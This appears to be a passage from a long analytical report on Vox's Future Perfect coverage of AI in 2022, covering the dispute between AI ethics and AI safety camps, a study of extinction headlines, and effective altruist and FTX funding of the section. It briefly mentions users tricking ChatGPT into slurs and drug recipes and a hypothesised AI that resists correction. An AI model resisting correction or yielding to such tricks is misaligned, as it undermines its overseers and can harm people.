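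The bad feeling was as strong as she described. That November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Until a few months earlier, he had thought ethics and safety were more or less the same thing.

DALL-E 2 supports part of Piper's claim about bias. The model did not do what OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI could not easily change it, so the company adjusted its inputs. Scott Alexander made a similar point in December 2022, after users had tricked ChatGPT into producing racist slurs and drug recipes. He wrote that people who wanted less racist AI and people who did not want AI to kill them had the same problem, which was that the leading companies could not control their products.

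But a biased image generator differs in kind from the machine in Piper's November feature. It has no plan and does not resist correction, and the engineers could trace part of its bias by counting words in captions. Better control would not settle the ethical question either. A company with complete control of its model would still have to decide how many of the bosses in its images should be women, and people with different interests would want different answers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, warned that the word "misalignment" can become a euphemism when the subject is a biased program that affects someone's job prospects or criminal record. By treating bias as the smaller case of a larger problem, Piper had also ranked the two, and the camps were arguing about that ranking.

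The comparison with climate research has a similar weakness. Scientists who study today's heatwaves agree that greenhouse gases will cause more warming, but many AI ethics researchers do not believe that an AI beyond human control is a serious possibility in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues identified this disbelief as arguably one of the roots of the dispute.

### The ethics side's case

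Several ethics researchers have put that view bluntly. Meredith Whittaker called the existential danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". In 2023, the linguist Emily Bender called even talk of a schism between the two groups ahistorical. She thought elites worried about extinction because they were "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". AI already harms other people, such as those who lose a job or a loan to a faulty program.

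Critics also blamed journalists. In August 2022, the month of Piper's article, *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reported concern among the experts interviewed that stories about superintelligence, though important, could distract from more pressing issues. One scholar said that the ease of telling such stories does not make superintelligence the greatest risk. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Dai later complained of "credulous, breathless coverage" that confused speculative dangers with present harms. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, similarly called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

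Bender's remark is a good argument about whom AI hurts first, but it explains why some people might believe in the larger danger without showing that they are wrong. The history that Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on AI bias, and the philosopher Émile Torres published in 2024 has the same limitation. It traces the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics through a group of movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism. If they are right, that is a reason to examine closely what these movements want, but it is little evidence about whether engineers can control a very capable machine.

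### How much of the division is real

Bristow and colleagues argued that the two camps are stereotypes. Both groups worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, think technology companies usually neglect their responsibilities, and support many of the same regulations. People also mix views from both camps. Someone may expect rapid progress and still think companies exaggerate the risk of extinction to impress investors, or fear extinction and still want open competition.

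The names of the two groups are also misleading. Calling only one group "safety" implies that a wrongful arrest caused by biased software is not a matter of safety for the person arrested, and calling the other "ethics" overlooks that longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Still, the division probably exists outside the press, since the three writers withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who had commented on their draft because the subject was so sensitive.

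They also found that the two groups differ in their values. Alignment researchers tend to consider the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already the most disadvantaged. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each risk is and still disagree about what to fund.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, put more weight on whether existential risk is real. If it is imaginary, money and attention should go elsewhere, but if it is real, telling people to stop discussing it is a serious mistake. Häggström, a mathematician whose own work is mostly on the safety side, thinks it is real. He had expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. Safety researchers almost never complained to him about ethicists'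 actual work.

This is hard to reconcile with Piper's report that many alignment researchers regarded corporate ethics work as public relations, or with the examples in Bristow and colleagues of people dismissing bias as a "pet issue". The asymmetry may also have an innocent explanation, since a group that believes its rival has more money and influence has more reason to complain. Häggström went on to make the same sort of argument as Bender, but against the other side, when he suggested that some ethicists deny the danger because their politics make it hard to imagine a catastrophe that strikes everyone equally.

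### Whether extinction warnings distract people

The two camps fought harder after ChatGPT, when public attention to AI became plentiful. If they had been fighting because the public was ignoring AI, as Piper suggested, they should have calmed down. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and ethics researchers objected that it put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing. Perhaps the camps were now competing for shares of a larger audience, but a shortage of attention alone no longer explains much of their hostility.

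Häggström pointed out that attention to one danger could either draw attention away from the other or add to it, since a frightening headline might also lead readers to take an interest in AI's other problems. He cited two early studies. Grunewald found that AI ethics had gained substantially on measures of attention and resources after the open letters of spring 2023, though much else changed that year. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems.

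The largest test came from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and partly in Britain. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions about one topic: AI destroying humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, or how much they would matter.

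The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment concern about AI's capacity to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered the immediate harms more likely.

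In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they made. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop. It is reasonable to treat the result as chance, but it is the only sign in the study of the effect the ethics camp feared.

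Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But they measured opinions just after people had finished reading. Ethics researchers also complain about where grants go, what legislators spend their time on, and companies that would rather discuss a future superintelligence than copyright or pay. A survey of newspaper readers cannot settle those complaints. It is also unclear whether talk of extinction is the best way to hold the public's interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such talk had failed to mobilise people for long, and that public concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

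### Where Samuel's article belongs

Samuel's April article belongs to AI ethics because it is about stereotypes and does not mention machines escaping control. Yet she took her remedies from Anthropic, a company founded to work on safety, and her main worry was that competition pushes companies to release systems they do not know how to fix. Alignment researchers share this worry for different reasons.

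In her article on DALL-E 2's bias, Samuel also asked whether anyone should be building and launching such models yet. According to Häggström, safety researchers long avoided talking about slowing AI down because they feared looking like Luddites, and began to discuss it more openly only with essays such as one that Alexander published in August 2022, four months after Samuel's article.

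## Effective altruist money, the FTX collapse and the section's independence

In August 2022, the same month Piper described the two camps, Matthews wrote about the money behind one of them. His feature on effective altruism put the movement's resources at about $26.6 billion. This was the combined wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who gave through Open Philanthropy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to "earn to give", the movement's phrase for taking a well-paid job to donate the income.

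Open Philanthropy had spent more than $480 million on longtermist causes since 2015. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and it gave away $132 million in about its first four months, a monthly rate about six times Open Philanthropy's average. To spend that fast, it made very large grants and gave more than 100 trusted people their own budgets to give away.

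Matthews wrote that AI had been a dominant concern of the movement for a decade. In 2015 he had thought the fear of superintelligent machines was ridiculous, but the speed of progress since then had changed his mind. He still doubted that anyone knew how to reduce the danger by spending money. He cited the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 to encourage safety research, and said nobody knew whether the grant had done that or had brought dangerous AI closer. Partly for that reason, he had not begun giving to AI causes himself and instead bought bed nets, which he knew would help.

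Matthews also worried that the movement depended on a few donors. Bankman-Fried's fortune had dropped from $25.9 billion in late March to $8.1 billion at the end of June, before recovering to $12.8 billion. Matthews warned that small, insular movements can "collapse in on themselves if mismanaged". He was thinking of falling markets and clumsy politics, and did not ask whether Bankman-Fried had made his money honestly. He disclosed in brackets that Future Perfect had received a project grant from Bankman-Fried's philanthropic arm, but did not give the amount.

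### November 2022

Three months later FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the company could not pay them. Much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A New Yorker essay, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, put the losses at $8 billion to $10 billion or more. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy.

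The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Samo Burja's *What the collapse of FTX means for effective altruism* puts the fund's commitments that year at more than $160 million. Safe development of AI came first among the fund's published aims, so alignment researchers lost a major backer, and those still waiting for a promised grant could no longer count on it. Open Philanthropy was now the only big funder of its kind, and Moskovitz's fortune had already halved from its peak the year before.

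On 13 November Piper messaged Bankman-Fried on Twitter. She did not expect a reply, because people under federal investigation rarely talk to reporters, but he answered at length. She published the exchange on 16 November in Vox's *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself*.

Bankman-Fried was crude about regulators, and said he had lost his customers' money through steps that each seemed reasonable until he added them up. Piper reminded him that he had once agreed that people must not do certain things even for a good cause. She asked whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and his reply suggested that it had.

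Many readers took this as a confession that his effective altruism had been a sham from the start. Others, commenting on the EA Forum post *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, thought he was talking only about moral limits on the pursuit of good results. If so, he may have believed in doing the most good but lied about accepting limits on how he did it, which would be little better for the movement. The messages don't show which reading is right. Molly White warned in *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing* that he was giving all these interviews to stay out of prison, and later that month he backed away from much of what he had told Piper.

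Bankman-Fried complained that he had been talking to a friend and had not meant the messages to be public. Piper replied on Twitter that they were not friends. On the forum, she argued that he had known he was speaking on the record. She had interviewed him in May, and he had grown impatient as she explained how on-the-record conversations work. Before publishing, she emailed him from her Vox address to say she was writing about what he had told her and to ask him to confirm that nobody had hacked his account. He confirmed it and raised no objection.

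Some effective altruists were not satisfied. They pointed to Piper's chatty tone and emoji, and said she had never asked Bankman-Fried for permission because she knew he would refuse. Piper wrote that it was not her job to protect EA, but she conceded part of the criticism. She changed her earlier statement that she thought he was comfortable with publication to say that he knew she was a journalist and that an article was coming. She also admitted taking less care than she would with most people, because some $10 billion was missing and the public needed to know how.

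Piper's critics were right that she could have put the question more directly. But Bankman-Fried had spoken to the New York Times and the Washington Post within days, so an email like hers gave him fair warning, and the public interest in his answers was enormous. The episode also shows that Piper would embarrass a donor to her own section, though it is weaker evidence of independence because he had already lost his fortune.

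Samuel's essay, *Effective altruism gave rise to Sam Bankman-Fried. Now it's facing a moral reckoning*, came out the same day. *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quoted her account of a lunch Bankman-Fried had as a student with Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement. MacAskill had suggested that someone so good at mathematics might help animals more by making money than by handing out leaflets. Samuel later questioned Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, about the movement's need for reform in Vox's podcast *Can effective altruism be redeemed?*, whose notes disclosed the FTX grant.

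### The $200,000

The grant came from Building a Stronger Future, a family foundation that Bankman-Fried ran with his brother Gabe. In August 2022 the foundation awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a 2023 reporting project, so the money was not for the AI articles of 2022. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got* describes the project's subject as "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress".

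Vox put the project on hold after the collapse. On 19 December a spokesperson told CNN that Future Perfect intended to give the remaining money to a restitution fund for FTX's victims if someone created one. Mediaite quoted the spokesperson as saying that $14,000 "was suspended" before the news broke. The word was presumably "spent", which would leave $186,000. The project was still on hold in January 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups and their donors.

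Matthews had discussed the grant a week before the CNN report, in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022). He wished the section had never taken the money, which had not helped its reporting and had put its reputation at risk. But he did not think the decision had been wrong at the time, because newsrooms were short of money and there was little reason to think this money was stolen. He wrote that giving it back was complicated because it might never reach the people who had lost their savings.

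That defence is reasonable when applied to the fraud, since FTX was then seen as one of the more responsible companies in its industry, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022). It is weaker when applied to the business itself, because Matthews's section took the money even though he told Vox readers in the same article that he regarded crypto as a whole as "a kind of royal scam". He also told them that in August he had called FTX's advertising to ordinary people morally questionable.

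Other newsrooms had taken more. In February 2022 the foundation promised $5 million to ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, for work on Covid-19, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. ProPublica had received $1.6 million of it, eight times Vox's grant. Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported that on 20 December ProPublica said it would return the money and pay for the reporting from other sources. The Intercept had received $500,000 of a promised $4 million and was still deciding what to do at the end of December, according to The Fine Print's *Sam Bankman-Fried's media money* (2022). The Block, a crypto news site, had hidden Bankman-Fried's money from its readers until December and did not plan to give it back. Vox did much better than The Block, but ProPublica's promise to return the money was better than Vox's because it did not depend on anyone setting up a fund.

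### The larger donors

The FTX grant was a small part of the section's outside funding. The EA Forum's entry on Future Perfect lists its major donors as the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the launch, James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy ever funded the section, although a list of major donors could omit a small grant. Open Philanthropy did include Piper's explainer on the threat from AI on its *In the News* page, which collects coverage of its own work and its grantees', but this shows only that it was pleased with the article.

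McClave deserves more attention than he got in 2022. He works at Jane Street, the New York trading firm where Bankman-Fried began his career, and he and his wife, Emily Berger, are the officers of the BEMC Foundation. According to CNN's Casey Tolan (2024), in *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group*, the foundation had given Future Perfect about $2.5 million in recent years. That is more than twelve times the FTX grant.

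McClave had also invested in Anthropic, taking part with Moskovitz in its first large funding round (Anthropic, 2021). He joined the next round in April 2022, when the company raised $580 million and named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor. So two of the section's donors had a financial interest in an AI company while the section's reporters were writing about AI. Also in April 2022, Samuel took her remedies for the race between AI companies from a paper by Anthropic's researchers.

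Nothing suggests that McClave had anything to do with her article, which also reported calls for companies to stop building new systems until ethics research caught up. An investor in an AI company would not obviously want that in print. But readers could not have weighed the connection unless someone told them about it, and Vox's rules might not have required anyone to. In its current guidelines, Vox (2026) promises to disclose when it writes about a company that is funding it. Anthropic was not funding Vox, but one of Vox's donors owned part of Anthropic, and the rule does not mention that situation.

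### The charge of a conflict of interest

Several commentators criticised the outlets that had taken Bankman-Fried's money. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* said recipients, including Vox, shared his foundation's values or were willing to adopt them for money, but added that it was hard to blame a newsroom for taking what it could get. The Spectator's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s media outlets must come clean* objected to his funding of left-leaning outlets that covered his favourite issues. Joe Concha told Fox News that some journalists demand transparency from others but do not practise it themselves.

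Concha's complaint fits The Block better than Vox, because Matthews had disclosed the grant in August, when Bankman-Fried was still a celebrated donor. None of these critics was writing mainly about AI. Applied to the AI coverage, their suspicion rests on the claims that people with a stake in AI paid for the section, that its reporters belonged to the same movement as those people, and that the reporters relied on the movement's biggest funder for their evidence.

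Future Perfect did take effective altruist money, but Vox says donors have no say in what it publishes. According to Matthews, the terms of the FTX grant gave Future Perfect ownership of its content and editorial control. An earlier version of Vox's guidelines (2018) also promised its newsrooms "complete editorial independence". Such promises offer more protection against donors who demand changes to an article than against donors who seek out and fund writers they already agree with.

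The order of events makes that second possibility more likely. Piper published her explainer on the danger of AI in December 2018, when the Rockefeller Foundation was funding the section and before McClave or Bankman-Fried had given it any money. Their money cannot have produced her opinion, though it may have helped her keep expressing it to a large audience.

The reporters also had personal ties to effective altruism, and were open about them. Piper first heard rumours of Future Perfect at an effective altruism conference, and said so at a later one. Matthews had pledged a tenth of his income to effective charities, and he wrote in August that he found it hard to be dispassionate about a movement that had changed his life. In December he added that his editor and most of the staff were not effective altruists. He also mentioned that people in Bankman-Fried's charitable and political networks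 had pitched him ideas a couple of times, with Bankman-Fried copied in. Matthews offered this as an example of how badly organised Bankman-Fried's giving was, but it also shows how easily a donor's circle could reach the section's head writer.

Although Matthews was a member of the movement, he called it "deeply immature and myopic" in a December article and partly blamed it for FTX's collapse. Bankman-Fried had once told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would keep playing a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so on average it looks worth playing. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.2, but the chance that anything survives is roughly 1 in 840. Matthews thought there was some evidence that Bankman-Fried had applied similar reasoning to running his companies.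 He also thought effective altruists needed firm limits on such reasoning.

He was gentler about longtermism and charities that depend on billionaires' money, arguing that neither had caused the collapse. He defended relying on billionaires by saying that good causes without a corporate lobby have always needed rich patrons, as did the lawyers who ended school segregation in the United States. The argument is respectable, but his own section also had rich patrons.

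The ties have since grown closer. Matthews and Walsh now work for Open Philanthropy, since renamed, and Piper writes for a magazine in which it invested. A job taken three years later is poor evidence about an article written in 2022, but it does show that these journalists and funders move in a small circle.

Piper relied on Cotra and Carlsmith for much of her November feature, and both worked for Open Philanthropy. Because Open Philanthropy was not paying Vox, this was more a weakness in her reporting than a financial conflict. She needed more sources who knew the arguments and rejected them.

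Future Perfect had a conflict of interest, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt its reporters' judgement. No evidence has come to light that the conflict distorted the coverage, such as a story that a donor killed or a change in tone after a grant arrived. In the August article that disclosed Bankman-Fried's grant, Matthews told readers that $30 million of the movement's money might have made AI more dangerous.

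Piper's feature itself offers better evidence of a slant. She left out Cotra's assumptions, Carlsmith's estimate and the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, and each omission made the danger look larger or more certain. The convictions she had held for years are enough to explain the omissions. Colleagues who did not share those convictions were Future Perfect's protection against such a slant, but the feature still ran with these omissions.
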